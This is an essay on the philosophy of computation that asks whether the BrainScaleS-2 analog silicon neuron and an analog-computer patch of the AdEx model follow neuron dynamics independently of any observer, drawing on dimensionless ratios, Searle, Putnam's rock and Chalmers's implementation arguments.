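The BrainScaleS neuron does not need the cell's units to run. When Müller and colleagues wrote, one of the standard programming interfaces for BrainScaleS-2 had no conversion to those units, and the developers were still planning one. Users set the neuron's parameters directly in hardware terms, and the neurons still spiked. Deleting the conversion rule after calibration would not change any voltage on the chip, so the rule is unlike the binary32 format, which engineers built into the processor's circuits.

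### The equations without units

How much the conversion rule contributes becomes clearer when the AdEx equations contain no units at all. The method is to measure each quantity in units that the neuron itself provides. Voltage starts from V_T and comes in multiples of Δ_T, time comes in multiples of the membrane time constant C/g_L, and current comes in multiples of g_L · Δ_T:

v = (V − V_T)/Δ_T

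s = t · g_L/C

ω = w/(g_L · Δ_T) and i = I/(g_L · Δ_T)

A change of 1 in v is a change of Δ_T in V, and a change of 1 in s takes a time of C/g_L. The left-hand side, C · dV/dt, therefore becomes g_L · Δ_T · dv/ds. Each term on the right also turns out to contain g_L · Δ_T. Dividing by it gives the first equation below, and the same substitutions in the equation for w give the second:

dv/ds = −(v − v_L) + exp(v) − ω + i

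(τ_w/τ_m) · dω/ds = (a/g_L) · (v − v_L) − ω

Here τ_m = C/g_L, and v_L = (E_L − V_T)/Δ_T is the resting value on the new scale. At a spike, v resets to v_r = (V_r − V_T)/Δ_T, and ω rises by b/(g_L · Δ_T).

The model has nine parameters: C, g_L, E_L, V_T, Δ_T, τ_w, a, b and V_r. Setting the zero of voltage and the units of voltage, time and current uses four of them. This leaves five dimensionless numbers, each a ratio of two voltages, two times, two conductances or two currents. If two AdEx neurons agree on all five, receive the same i and have the same cut-off on the v scale, their solutions are the same curve, however large their voltages are and however fast they change.

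Leaving the units out of an equation does not make it dimensionless. *Syn2Logic* also includes a model by Eugene Izhikevich, which it calls dimensionless. The model's first equation is dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I, and the numbers 0.04, 5 and 140 work only if v is in millivolts and t in milliseconds. *Syn2Logic* gives the reset value as −65 mV, and entering it in volts, as −0.065, would produce nonsense. Izhikevich's numbers still depend on the units, whereas the units in the AdEx equations above have cancelled.

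### A chip setting that matches the cell

The five ratios can be used to calculate the settings BrainScaleS-2 would need to match Brette and Gerstner's neuron. The settings below come from this calculation, not from a published experiment. They use a speed-up of 1,000, the voltage rule V_hardware = 10 · V_bio + 1300 mV, and the reset voltage from *Syn2Logic*.

| Parameter | Cell | Chip setting | Range on BrainScaleS-2 |
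|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance C | 281 pF | 2.47 pF | up to 2.47 pF |
| Leak conductance g_L | 30 nS | 264 nS | about 2.7 nS to 4.1 µS |
| Membrane time constant C/g_L | 9.37 ms | 9.37 µs | 0.6 to 915 µs |
| Resting value E_L | −70.6 mV | 594 mV | 0 to 1 V |
| Soft threshold V_T | −50.4 mV | 796 mV | not listed |
| Slope Δ_T | 2 mV | 20 mV | 13 to more than 91 mV |
| Reset V_r | −60 mV | 700 mV | not listed |
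| Adaptation time constant τ_w | 144 ms | 144 µs | 22 to 853 µs |
| Adaptation conductance a | 4 nS | 35 nS | 30 to 1,065 nS (unit corrected) |
| Increase per spike b | 80.5 pA | 7.1 nA | from 0, no upper limit |

Every value with a listed range falls inside it, though a only just does. The ratios then agree:

| Ratio | Cell | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| (E_L − V_T)/Δ_T | −20.2/2 = −10.1 | −202/20 = −10.1 |
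| (V_r − V_T)/Δ_T | −9.6/2 = −4.8 | −96/20 = −4.8 |
| τ_w/τ_m | 144/9.37 = 15.4 | 144/9.37 = 15.4 |
| a/g_L | 4/30 = 0.13 | 35/264 = 0.13 |
| b/(g_L · Δ_T) | 80.5/60 = 1.34 | 7.1/5.3 = 1.34 |

Currents on the chip are about 88 times those in the cell. This factor follows from the capacitances, the voltage factor and the speed-up, so nobody has to choose it separately.

Not every pair of AdEx neurons can match in this way. The Brian2 script uses the same capacitance, leak, thresholds and slope as Brette and Gerstner's neuron, but its adaptation time constant is 40 milliseconds, so its τ_w/τ_m is 4.3, while theirs is 15.4. No conversion of volts or seconds will turn one neuron into the other, because a conversion changes both time constants by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

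### Finding the conversion by measurement

Suppose the engineers set up the chip as in the table and then lost their notes. A technician has the chip and the cell's parameters but no conversion rule. The technician injects currents, records voltages and finds a slope of 20 millivolts, a soft threshold of 796 millivolts and a membrane time constant of 9.37 microseconds.

The slope is 2 millivolts in the cell and 20 on the chip, so the voltage factor has to be 10. Ten times −50.4 is −504, so the offset has to be 1300 millivolts to reach 796. The ratio of the two membrane time constants gives the speed-up of 1,000. The technician has now completed the rule using only three of the measurements, and can test it on the others. If the rule is right, the chip should rest at 594 millivolts, reset to 700, and have an adaptation time of 144 microseconds, whereas a chip with other settings would fail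 this test.

So the designers, not the technician, chose the factor of 10, and they did so before they set the circuit. The settings left a physical trace of that choice, much as someone can work out the scale of a model bridge by measuring it, if they know the real bridge's dimensions.

In *Reproduction of AdEx dynamics on neuromorphic hardware through data embedding and simulation-based inference* (2024), Huhle, Kaiser and colleagues show that something like the technician's first step is feasible. They chose four settings of a BrainScaleS-2 neuron by hand, recorded one millisecond of its membrane voltage, and had an algorithm search for settings that would produce such a recording. The algorithm narrowed the search to a small region around the true settings. It did best on the reset voltage and the adaptation time constant, while an error in another setting could partly mask an error in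 b. However, its task was easier than that of a technician who starts with an unknown chip and a description of a cell, because it had learned from many recordings of the same system and was looking for control settings.

There are three limits on how firmly the measurements determine the rule.

The rule depends on which cell the technician compares the chip with. With a factor of 20, the same chip would match a cell whose slope is 1 millivolt and whose other voltage differences are also half as large. A person who used that factor would not be wrong about the chip, but would be choosing to compare it with a different cell. The chip matches both cells, and every other cell with the same five ratios, whether or not anyone makes the comparison.

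The equation also needs enough structure to determine the conversion. The leak alone does not determine the voltage factor, because a decay from 24 to 12 millivolts above rest takes exactly as many time constants as a decay from 480 to 240. One could even invert the voltages, since only the resting voltage and the time constant would have to correspond. Between spikes, then, little in a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron determines how its volts correspond to a cell's, although the case for treating the membrane circuit as an exception seemed clearest there, where it has no digital parts. The threshold and the reset voltage determine the correspondence in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment, where the exponential term was switched off, and the exponential determines it in the full AdEx circuit.

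Finally, real circuits match the model only approximately. If one of Schmitt and colleagues' neurons has exactly the right reset and threshold but a resting voltage of 0.96 volts instead of 1, the distance from reset to threshold gives a voltage factor of 20, while the distance from reset to rest gives 18.3, so no affine map fits all three voltages. The technician could pick the best compromise, but the result would depend slightly on how "best" is defined. The conversion is therefore partly a matter of convention, but only within the limits set by the circuit's errors.

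### Why a conventional unit is harmless

Measurement theory separates the conventional part of a number from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that some relations between numbers, such as the ratio of two Celsius temperatures, do not correspond to relations between the things measured. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the conversions that preserve all the information in them. Lengths and durations allow only multiplication by a positive number, while Celsius temperatures also allow the addition of a constant. The BrainScaleS rule for converting time only multiplies, and the rule for voltage also adds a constant.

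One reply to Searle uses mass, which is among his own examples of an intrinsic feature. The number assigned to a stone's mass depends on the unit, and people could have chosen a unit other than the kilogram. If a free choice in assigning numbers made the thing they describe observer-relative, the stone's mass would be observer-relative too. An assignment can therefore be partly conventional and still report a fact that does not depend on convention. Dresner (2010), in *Measurement-Theoretic Representation and Computation-Theoretic Realization*, connects the theory of measurement with the question of what it takes for a physical system to realize a computation.

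The reply only partly answers Searle's original argument. He could say that a stone has its mass before anyone assigns a number to it, whereas a pattern of charges is not a symbol until someone treats it as one, so the assignment has nothing to measure. That is the point in dispute about digital computers, and an analogy with mass will not settle it. The analogy is much closer for the silicon neuron, because Searle already accepts that the voltage exists.

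The BrainScaleS rule pairs durations on the chip with durations in a cell, and nothing in the theory of units justifies that pairing. Converting kilograms to pounds, by contrast, gives a second number for the mass of the same stone.

The equations without units supply the missing step. In the matched setting above, suppose the chip's voltage takes 18.7 microseconds to make some change, which is two of the chip's membrane time constants. The corresponding change in the cell takes 18.7 milliseconds, which is two of the cell's. The scaling convention therefore consists of two ordinary changes of unit, each within one system, and a factual claim that the two ratios are equal. That claim can be false, as it would be for the decay of w in the Brian2 neuron, whose adaptation is shorter.

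Whether a conversion is needed may also depend on what one takes the chip to implement. According to *Computational Implementation* (2016), a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. That theory concerns models that give step-by-step instructions, so applying it to a differential equation extends it beyond its intended scope. If one applies it anyway, the chip implements an AdEx model with a threshold of 796 millivolts and a time constant of 9.37 microseconds, and no conversion is needed. A conversion is necessary only for the further claim that the chip behaves like a particular nerve cell.

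The dispute was over whether the chip's likeness to a nerve cell needs an observer, and it does not for the features that the AdEx equations describe. Searle could still insist that the chip does not *represent* a nerve cell unless somebody uses it that way, and the five ratios do not refute this.

### Noise and speed

The five ratios cover only what is in the equations. Real voltages also fluctuate, and the size of the fluctuations divided by Δ_T is another dimensionless number, which could differ between two neurons that have the same five ratios.

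Heat makes the voltage on any capacitor fluctuate, typically by √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and C is the capacitance. This comes to about 41 microvolts for the chip's 2.47 picofarads and about 4 microvolts for the cell's 281 picofarads. Dividing each voltage by the corresponding Δ_T gives about 0.002 in both cases, but this agreement is a coincidence. If the engineers had used a voltage factor of 20, Δ_T on the chip would be 40 millivolts, and the chip's ratio would fall to 0.001 while the other five ratios stayed the same.

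Unlike a choice between volts and millivolts, the choice of conversion factor has a physical effect. A larger factor reduces the neuron's noise relative to its slope, until the voltages no longer fit within the chip's range. Once the engineers have set the circuit, the ratio of noise to slope is a fact that anyone can measure.

Thermal fluctuations of this size are only a lower limit on the noise. Transistors in the amplifiers add more to the circuit, and ion channels opening and closing at random add more to a nerve cell. Huhle and colleagues ran the same BrainScaleS-2 neuron several times with identical settings. The recordings agreed closely up to the second spike and then drifted apart, although the overall pattern of firing stayed the same. A cell's recordings would drift apart too, but there is no reason to expect the same rate. That difference could be serious for someone who studies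 the timing of individual spikes, while someone who studies firing patterns might not notice it.

Absolute speed also drops out of the equations without units. Schmidt and colleagues sent a pulse of activity along a chain of 190 groups of neurons on the wafer system. It took 60 microseconds, which they report as about 600 milliseconds in biological terms. Within the chain, uniform acceleration would leave every ratio of times unchanged, so no comparison of one neuron with another would reveal it. (The digital parts that carry the spikes have delays of their own, which need not fit the same scale.)

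The chip's speed is still real in a way that the digital simulation's was not, because an operator could pause the simulation overnight. On BrainScaleS-2, as Müller and colleagues explain, nobody can interrupt the analog dynamics or repeat them exactly, and the electronics that control an experiment have to time their commands to within about ten billionths of a second. A charged membrane with a time constant of 9.37 microseconds will lose most of its charge in 20 microseconds, even if the engineers label that interval 20 milliseconds. Anything outside the chip that has to react to the neuron must therefore do so on a timescale of microseconds.

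## The same equation on a general-purpose analog computer

Engineers built the BrainScaleS circuit to follow the AdEx equations. A general-purpose analog computer can follow them too, though none of its parts was designed to model neurons. Its user connects the parts with cables for one problem and rearranges them for the next. If this machine also follows a neuron equation whether or not anyone interprets it, then following the equation cannot distinguish a silicon neuron from it.

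### Integrators, summers and a patch panel

Small machines of this kind are still on sale. *First Steps* (Fischer and Ulmann, 2023) explains how to use a desktop model called The Analog Thing. Its front is a patch panel, a board of sockets connected to separate computing elements. A summer adds voltages, an inverter reverses a voltage's sign, and a potentiometer is a knob that multiplies a voltage by a number between 0 and 1.

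The integrator is the element that makes differential equations possible. It contains a resistor R, a capacitor C and an amplifier. An input voltage drives a current through the resistor, and the current charges the capacitor. *Analog Explorations of Quantum State Measurement* (2026) gives the result:

V_out = −(1/RC) · ∫ V_in dt

The output is therefore the accumulated input with its sign reversed, and RC sets how fast it accumulates. Users usually express this speed as a time-scale factor, k₀. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) defines k₀ so that an integrator with k₀ = 1 takes one second to turn a constant input of −1 into an output of 1. With k₀ = 10, it takes a tenth of a second.

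The Analog Thing works between −10 and +10 volts, but its users treat that range as running from −1 to 1, so the numbers −1 and 1 here represent −10 and +10 volts. Every quantity in a problem has to fit inside that range. Fischer and Ulmann point out that a model of the world's population does not need millions of volts, because the user scales the population down.

Each operation in the equation needs its own element. *Reconfigurable Analog Computers* (2025) explains that calculating a(b + c) requires one adder and one multiplier, and that a bigger problem needs a bigger machine. A digital processor would reuse the same few circuits.

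### Patching a leaky neuron with adaptation

Take the AdEx neuron without its exponential term and without spikes. What remains is a leaky membrane that an adaptation current holds back:

τ_m · dV/dt = −(V − E_L) − w/g_L + I/g_L

τ_w · dw/dt = a · (V − E_L) − w

With the parameters of Brette and Gerstner's neuron and a steady 300 picoamperes injected by an electrode, the membrane never gets more than 10 millivolts above rest. In that range, the missing exponential term would add less than half a picoampere, so leaving it out has little effect.

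The user has to choose scales. Let 10 volts on the machine stand for 20 millivolts above rest, and call this variable x. Let 10 volts elsewhere on the machine stand for 60 picoamperes of adaptation current, and call that y. With time s counted in membrane time constants, the equations become:

dx/ds = 0.5 − x − 0.1y

dy/ds = 0.087x − 0.065y

The 0.065 is the ratio of the two time constants, 9.37/144. The other numbers come from the conductances and the chosen scales. The patch needs two integrators, A and B, one inverter and four potentiometers:

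1. Connect a constant +1 to A through a potentiometer set to 0.5. This is the injected current.
2. Connect A's output straight back to A's input. Because integrators reverse signs, the output is −x, which is just what the leak requires.
3. Send −x through the inverter to get x, and then through a potentiometer at 0.087 to B. The membrane voltage now drives adaptation.
4. Return B's output, −y, to B's own input through a potentiometer at 0.065, so that adaptation fades.
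5. Send −y to A as well, through a potentiometer at 0.1, so that adaptation pulls the membrane voltage down.

With k₀ = 1,000 on both integrators, one membrane time constant takes a millisecond. Calculated for ideal parts, x should rise to 4.85 volts in about 5 milliseconds and then fall to 4.41 volts, while y rises to 5.88 volts. In the cell, this corresponds to the membrane voltage peaking 9.7 millivolts above rest after 47 milliseconds, then slowly falling to 8.8 millivolts above rest as the adaptation current reaches 35 picoamperes.

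The variable y has its own scale because the machine is accurate to only about two decimal places on its range from −1 to 1. If 10 volts had stood for 600 picoamperes, y would have settled at 0.059, and an error of 0.01 would have been a sixth of the signal.

Small settings such as 0.065 are also hard to dial in by hand. THAT Docs' *The Hindmash-Rose-model of neuronal bursting*, a guide to patching a more elaborate neuron, solves this by slowing down one integrator. Here the user could give B a k₀ of 10 instead of 1,000, raise its two potentiometers to 0.87 and 0.65, and use input sockets that multiply by ten. The curves would be the same. But if the user slowed B without making the other changes, adaptation would become a hundred times slower relative to the membrane, and the machine would solve the equation for a different neuron. Changing k₀ alone affects only the speed if the user changes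 it on both integrators together. The machine in *Analog Computing for Molecular Dynamics* (2021) avoids the problem because all its integrators share one k₀.

Ulmann and colleagues also describe a HALT mode, which stops the integration so that the user can read the voltages. Users cannot halt the analog neurons on BrainScaleS-2 in this way, so in this one respect the analog computer is closer to the digital simulation than they are.

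### One patch, several subjects

Nothing on the panel is labelled "neuron". The same five connections fit at least two other systems:

| Part of the patch | Neuron | Mass on a spring | Heated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Membrane voltage above rest | Velocity of the mass | Temperature above outdoors |
| y | Adaptation current | Pull of the spring | Power of a slow air conditioner |
| Constant input | Injected current | Steady push | Heater |
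| −x back to A | Leak | Friction | Heat loss through the walls |
| −y back to B | Adaptation fades | The spring relaxes | The air conditioner winds down |

The spring relaxes because its far end is attached to a piston in oil, which slowly gives way. Setting the 0.065 potentiometer to zero would correspond to locking the piston, and the patch would then fit an ordinary mass on a spring with friction.

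Users of analog computers have long relied on the fact that one equation can describe different physical systems. *Block Programming for Physical Systems* (1966) lists resistors, springs and heat conductors under the same relationship, in which a flow or force is proportional to the difference between two quantities. The Analog Thing's *THAT First Steps* shows a patch that models a car's suspension and notes that it also applies to earthquake safety and circuit design. According to THAT Docs, FitzHugh and Nagumo's nonlinear neuron model from the 1960s is basically equivalent to an equation that Balthasar van der Pol devised in 1920 while working on vacuum tubes.

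So the patch is ambiguous in the same way as the digital run that could describe either a membrane or a laboratory sample. Every variable in the patch is a voltage, whatever it stands for. In the neuron column, the scale for y converts volts into picoamperes, whereas the BrainScaleS rule had volts on both sides.

The argument from dimensionless numbers still works here, even though the observer seems to have a bigger role. A technician who measured the patch would find that its two time constants have a ratio of 15.4, as in the cell. The cell's other ratio, a/g_L, is 0.13, and on the machine it is 0.1 × 0.087/0.065, which is also 0.13. If the user had picked another scale for y, one of the settings 0.1 and 0.087 would have gone up and the other down by the same factor, leaving their product unchanged. The likeness between the patch and the neuron is therefore as much a physical fact as it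 was on the BrainScaleS chip, but nothing in the patch makes it a likeness of the neuron rather than of the spring.

### What separates this machine from a silicon neuron

One possible difference is the kind of quantity involved. Bernd Ulmann calls an analogy direct if the machine and its subject work by the same physical principles, and indirect if they don't (reported in a chapter on neuromorphic chips in Štukelj 2020, *Significance of Neural Noise*). The silicon membrane seems to be a direct analogy, since a voltage on a capacitor represents a voltage across a membrane, while an analog computer that models a spring is an indirect one.

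The case is less clear when the analog computer models a neuron. The cable from A's output back to its input puts a resistor alongside the integrator's capacitor, so charge leaks off the capacitor at a rate proportional to the voltage on it. This is very nearly what happens in the silicon membrane. The same wiring is therefore a direct analogy of the membrane's leak and an indirect one of the spring's friction, so whether an analogy is direct depends on what we compare the circuit with.

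The adaptation circuit on BrainScaleS-2 blurs the line from the other side. In the AdEx equations w is a current. But a capacitor stores a voltage, and the chip needs something that lasts for the length of the adaptation time constant. Billaudelle and colleagues therefore hold adaptation as a voltage, V_w, on a capacitor of its own. An amplifier acts as a resistor and lets V_w decay towards a reference voltage, V_ref. A second output stage of the same amplifier, about twelve times stronger, then delivers a current to the membrane:

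I_w = g_w · (V_ref − V_w)

The analog computer treats y the same way. It stores adaptation as a voltage on integrator B, which reaches A's capacitor only as a current through a resistor. So the silicon neuron realizes the membrane voltage as a voltage, but the adaptation current is also a voltage for most of the circuit and becomes a current only at the last step.

It makes little difference whether V_w or I_w is called the adaptation variable. They are proportional once V_ref is subtracted, and the factor between them is a measurable conductance. Either would also meet Brinz's demand for a measurable property in proportion to each variable. However, the silicon neuron can't be defended as an exception to Searle on the grounds that each quantity in the model appears as the same kind of quantity in the circuit, because this is true of the membrane but of only part of the adaptation circuit.

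The silicon neuron and the analog computer differ more clearly in how they produce the exponential term. On the chip, the physics of a single transistor supplies it. An analog computer has to calculate it by solving a differential equation. The user adds a variable z that starts at exp(v) and obeys dz/ds = z · dv/ds, which takes another integrator and at least one multiplier.

Even this is a difference of degree. *Development of a Multi-Compartment Neuron Model Emulation* (2012), a Heidelberg thesis, describes translating the AdEx equations directly into a circuit of amplifiers. This is close to what a user does at a patch panel, except that the chip's wiring can't be changed afterwards. Chips such as NeuroDyn fall in between. In *Biophysical Neural Spiking and Bursting Dynamics in Reconfigurable Analog VLSI*, Yu, Sejnowski and Cauwenberghs used it to run several neuron models by changing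 the parameters of one programmable analog circuit. A silicon neuron looks like an analog computer permanently wired for one problem, with a few shortcuts from transistor physics.

### Is the intrinsic part a computation?

People have always called the patched machine a computer. If the silicon neuron is a version of that machine, then perhaps it computes intrinsically, which would contradict Searle. Whether it computes depends on what makes an analog process a computation.

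In *Analog and Digital* (1971), David Lewis discusses how analog machines represent numbers, such as 137 by a resistor set to 137 ohms. He also imagines a multiplier made of containers. Fluid runs into one container at a rate proportional to y for a time proportional to x, so the amount collected is proportional to xy.

Lewis defines analog representation as representation by physical magnitudes that are basic, or nearly basic, in a good formulation of physics. He adds this restriction because allowing any physical magnitude would let in digital machines. For example, 36 voltages can be read as a binary number, with each positive voltage as 1 and each negative voltage as 0. A formula can define that number in terms of the voltages, so it is a physical magnitude too. A formulation of physics is good if it meets ordinary standards such as economy and elegance. Those standards are ours, so the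 definition depends slightly on an observer, but any sensible formulation would treat voltage as simpler than the 36-voltage formula. V_w minus its reference voltage would easily qualify as basic or nearly basic.

Lewis's definition separates analog from digital representation, but it does not explain why 137 ohms should represent anything, which is the important question in the dispute with Searle.

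The philosopher Corey Maley, who builds on Lewis, treats representation as essential to computing. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022), he defines a computer as a mechanism that manipulates representations by changing the property that does the representing. If 86 volts represent the number 86, a circuit that changes the voltage may be computing, but a person who warms the circuit with a hair dryer is not. In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley adds that magnitudes are already ordered from smaller to larger, so a match between two magnitudes need not be arbitrary.

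Maley claims that whether a brain computes is then "not a matter of perspective". That follows only if representation in the brain is not a matter of perspective either. His example is a moth whose nerve cells fire faster as a bat's calls get louder, and which flies away or takes evasive action depending on the firing rate. The rate guides the moth in dealing with the bat, so there is some reason to say that it represents the bat's closeness without anyone interpreting it. The voltage of a silicon neuron on a laboratory bench is ordered and the circuit responds to it, but it doesn't guide the circuit in dealing with anything. Maley himself says that someone who slides two sticks back and forth is not computing if the lengths don't represent anything, although the same movements on a slide rule would be a calculation.

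Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation does not require representation. On this account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to transform some variable according to a rule that does not depend on what the variable is made of. *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020), also by Maley, quotes Piccinini's rough description of analog computers as systems that manipulate continuous variables to solve certain differential equations. The silicon neuron fits that description well.

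A heart does not compute, because its function is to move blood, and a variable that only rose and fell in the right rhythm would not do that. A silicon neuron is like the heart if its function is to produce a real voltage. If its function is instead to produce the right curve in any medium, it computes, but then it doesn't matter that the membrane voltage is a voltage. So the real voltage, which made the silicon neuron look less dependent on interpretation than a digital simulation, contributes nothing to its being a computer.

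A chip gets its function from the people who make and use it. Štukelj readily accepts this for engineered devices, holding that anything used as a computer is one. He also points out that a neuromorphic chip may resemble the brain without computing what the brain computes. An engineer may copy the brain's organisation to save energy on a problem that has nothing to do with brains. The chip's resemblance to a neuron can then be entirely physical, but it does not determine what the chip computes.

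Horsman and colleagues include the user in their definition of computation. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (Abreu, 2023) summarises their framework as holding that a machine implements a computation if there is a known procedure for encoding inputs into it and another for decoding its outputs. For the patched neuron, encoding means turning 300 picoamperes into a setting of 0.5, and decoding means turning 4.85 volts into 9.7 millivolts. On this view, the voltages between those two steps are a physical process that someone uses to compute.

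Ulmann and colleagues distinguish generating a function from computing one. An idealised analog computer can generate exactly those functions of time that solve a system of polynomial differential equations, and the patched neuron's curve is one of them. To compute f(x), the user encodes x in the machine's starting state and reads the answer from a voltage as it settles, waiting longer for a more accurate answer. In that sense analog machines can compute the same functions as Turing machines, at least over a bounded range of inputs. But this result depends on encoding and reading, without which the machine only generates a curve.

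### The price of escaping Searle

Defenders of the silicon neuron therefore face a dilemma. If its independence from observers comes from its physics, such as charge leaking from a capacitor, Searle can agree and still deny that it is computing. If they insist that it computes, they need something more than the physics. In the accounts above, this is mostly representation or use, both of which Searle says an observer provides.

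They could give up the word "computation" and adopt the account of analog simulation in Trenholme's *Analog Simulation* (1994). Trenholme analyses analog simulation, unlike symbolic simulation, as a near match between the causal structures of two processes. He also proposes a naturalistic version that could help explain adaptive behaviour without appealing to representations. The silicon neuron and the cell would match in this way even if nobody had ever observed either.

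The drawback is that such a match is never exclusive, because the mass on its spring would match the chip as well. The silicon neuron also could not be used to show that brains compute intrinsically. This is still the simplest reply to the narrower question of whether every way of running a neuron model depends on interpretation as a digital simulation does, since that question is about following the equation and the word "computation" adds nothing to it.

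Someone who wants to keep the word "computation" could follow Maley and look for representations that don't depend on a user. That might work for a moth, and perhaps for a chip that steers a robot away from obstacles. But it requires a theory of representation that Searle would accept. Even with such a theory, a circuit that computes in the robot would stop computing when moved to a lab bench, though its own dynamics hadn't changed.

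Alternatively, one could accept that computation requires a user, as Horsman and colleagues do. This concedes Searle's conclusion about computation, but the user chooses only how to encode the input and decode the output, not how the voltage changes in between. As Preston's banknote suggests, it may be enough that somebody set up the code once. An awkward consequence is that having a manual could be the only reason one chip computes and another with identical voltages does not.

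The boldest reply uses the theory from *Computational Implementation*, extended to differential equations. On this theory, a system implements a model if the model accurately describes it, so the silicon neuron would compute without any observer. But so would the mass on its spring, the heated room and a cooling cup of tea, and it would be hard to say what anyone had learned about the chip by calling it a computer.

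## A leaking tank, a sliding puck and a clock: what a free choice of mapping can create

The spring and the heated room share an equation with a neuron because each of their variables stays proportional to one of the neuron's. The BrainScaleS rule, an affine map, is almost as simple. But nothing so far has shown that a mapping must be simple. If people may use any mapping, far more things might obey the neuron equation, and we would learn little about a silicon neuron by finding that it does too.

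### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam made a more careful argument for a claim similar to Searle's about the wall that runs WordStar. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

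Putnam's example pairs an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. He assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. He groups the physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute as s₁, those of the second minute as s₂, and so on up to s₇. He then defines a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a stands for A and b for B, the rock has done everything the automaton does.

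The same method works for the digital simulation of the leak. That program took V from −40 to −43, and its next value would be −45.625. If s₁ stands for −40, s₂ for −43 and s₃ for −45.625, the rock is simulating a leaky membrane at one update per minute.

Chalmers replies that an automaton's rule specifies what would follow each state, not just what happens on one occasion, so a system implements the automaton only if its physical states would follow one another in the corresponding way. The rock fails this test for two reasons. First, if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled slightly and might have entered a state outside all seven groups. Second, Putnam argues that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but Chalmers points out that the proof also relies on what the surroundings do during that next minute.

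The mapping also fails for states that never came up. The leak program would take −50 to −51.75, but no state of the rock corresponds to −50. If someone picked one, there would be no reason to expect the rock to go from it to a state corresponding to −51.75. Putnam's mapping captures only what Chalmers calls a trace, the list of states on a single run. Bishop (2002) defends just this weaker result in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, arguing that every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite period.

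What a circuit is can depend on events that never happen. Suppose a technician cuts the wire to a silicon neuron's reset switch while the membrane is at rest. No voltage changes, yet the circuit is no longer an integrate-and-fire neuron, and the wire stays cut whether or not anyone interprets the circuit.

### Chalmers's clock and dial

Chalmers then shows that his two objections are easy to get around. Suppose an object contains a clock, meaning any part that goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whichever position someone sets. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and the dial provides spare states for the runs that did not happen. With the dial at its first position, the clock's states could stand for the run that starts at −40, and with the dial at its second, for the run that starts at −50. Chalmers proves that any object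 with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

He concludes that such automata have very little structure. Each consists of one or more sequences of states that end in a loop. The leak program has this structure too, since V stays at one value after about a hundred updates.

Implementing an automaton is much more demanding when it has inputs, because its next state then depends on the input as well as on the present state. But Chalmers finds that an object with a dial and a record of all its inputs still implements every automaton with the right input-output behaviour. With such a record attached, a machine that always outputs zero would implement another machine that checks whether each input number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the automaton's state into several components and requires each to correspond to a separate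 region of the physical system that can vary independently of the others.

An AdEx circuit seems likely to pass, since it stores V on one capacitor and adaptation on another. But Chalmers's automata step through a finite list of states, whereas a voltage varies continuously.

### A leaking tank

Putnam's trick depended on joining unrelated states with "or". A water level or a voltage is already a single quantity, so continuous systems might appear safe from the trick.

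Picture a straight-sided tank that empties through a long, narrow tube at the bottom. Water runs out of an ordinary hole at a rate proportional to the square root of the depth, but slow flow through a narrow tube is roughly proportional to the depth itself. If h is the depth and τ the tank's time constant, then

dh/dt = −h/τ

This is the leak equation. If τ is 100 seconds and the water starts 24 centimetres deep, it will be 8.8 centimetres deep after 100 seconds. If each centimetre counts as one millivolt above rest and each 100 seconds as 10 milliseconds, the tank matches a membrane that starts 24 millivolts above rest and falls to 8.8 millivolts above rest in 10 milliseconds.

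The tank also matches a membrane in how it responds to inputs. A jug of water that raises the level by 5 centimetres does so at any depth, just as a fixed packet of charge raises a membrane's voltage by the charge divided by the capacitance, whatever the voltage was before. This is true of the tank even if nobody pours the water. The tank and the membrane are therefore both leaky integrators, which add up what arrives and lose it at a rate proportional to what they hold.

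But the tank has no threshold or reset, and no affine map can supply them. Adding them requires a physical change, such as fitting a siphon, whereas a definition was enough to give the rock an automaton. The siphon is a tube that rises inside the tank, bends over and comes down outside. When the water covers the bend, the siphon drains the tank quickly until the tube's mouth sucks in air. Suppose the bend is 26.5 centimetres above the mouth and a steady inflow holds the water 24 centimetres above it. The tank then has the proportions of Schmitt and colleagues' neuron, which rests 24 millivolts above its reset voltage and fires at 26.5.

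### A puck on smooth ice

A puck that slides without friction at one metre per second looks nothing like a leaking membrane. Its position x, in metres, obeys

x′ = 1

where the dash means the rate of change per second. Now define a new quantity, u = exp(−x). As the puck moves, u changes at the rate

u′ = −exp(−x) · x′ = −u

This is the leak equation again, with a time constant of one second. If u = 1 counts as 24 millivolts above rest, the puck matches the membrane as well as the tank did.

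Unlike the rock, the puck matches from other starting points too. It moves at the same speed wherever it starts, so u decays correctly from any positive value. The definition of u contains no "or" and assigns exactly one value to each position.

The trouble starts with inputs. Suppose a packet of charge raises the membrane by some amount, so that u has to rise by d. The puck then has to jump from x to

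x − ln(1 + d · exp(x))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an input of 12 millivolts, d is 0.5, and the jumps are:

| Puck's position | u | Membrane above rest | Jump back for a 12 mV input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 24 mV | 0.41 m |
| 1 m | 0.37 | 8.8 mV | 0.86 m |
| 2 m | 0.14 | 3.2 mV | 1.55 m |
| 3 m | 0.05 | 1.2 mV | 2.40 m |

An ordinary push doesn't do this, because it changes the puck's speed but not, at that instant, its position. Doubling the speed gives u′ = −2u, which describes a membrane with half the time constant and no immediate change in voltage. Lifting the puck and putting it down 0.41 metres further back would multiply u by 1.5, wherever the puck was. That would add 12 millivolts at the start of the run but only 4.4 after the first metre.

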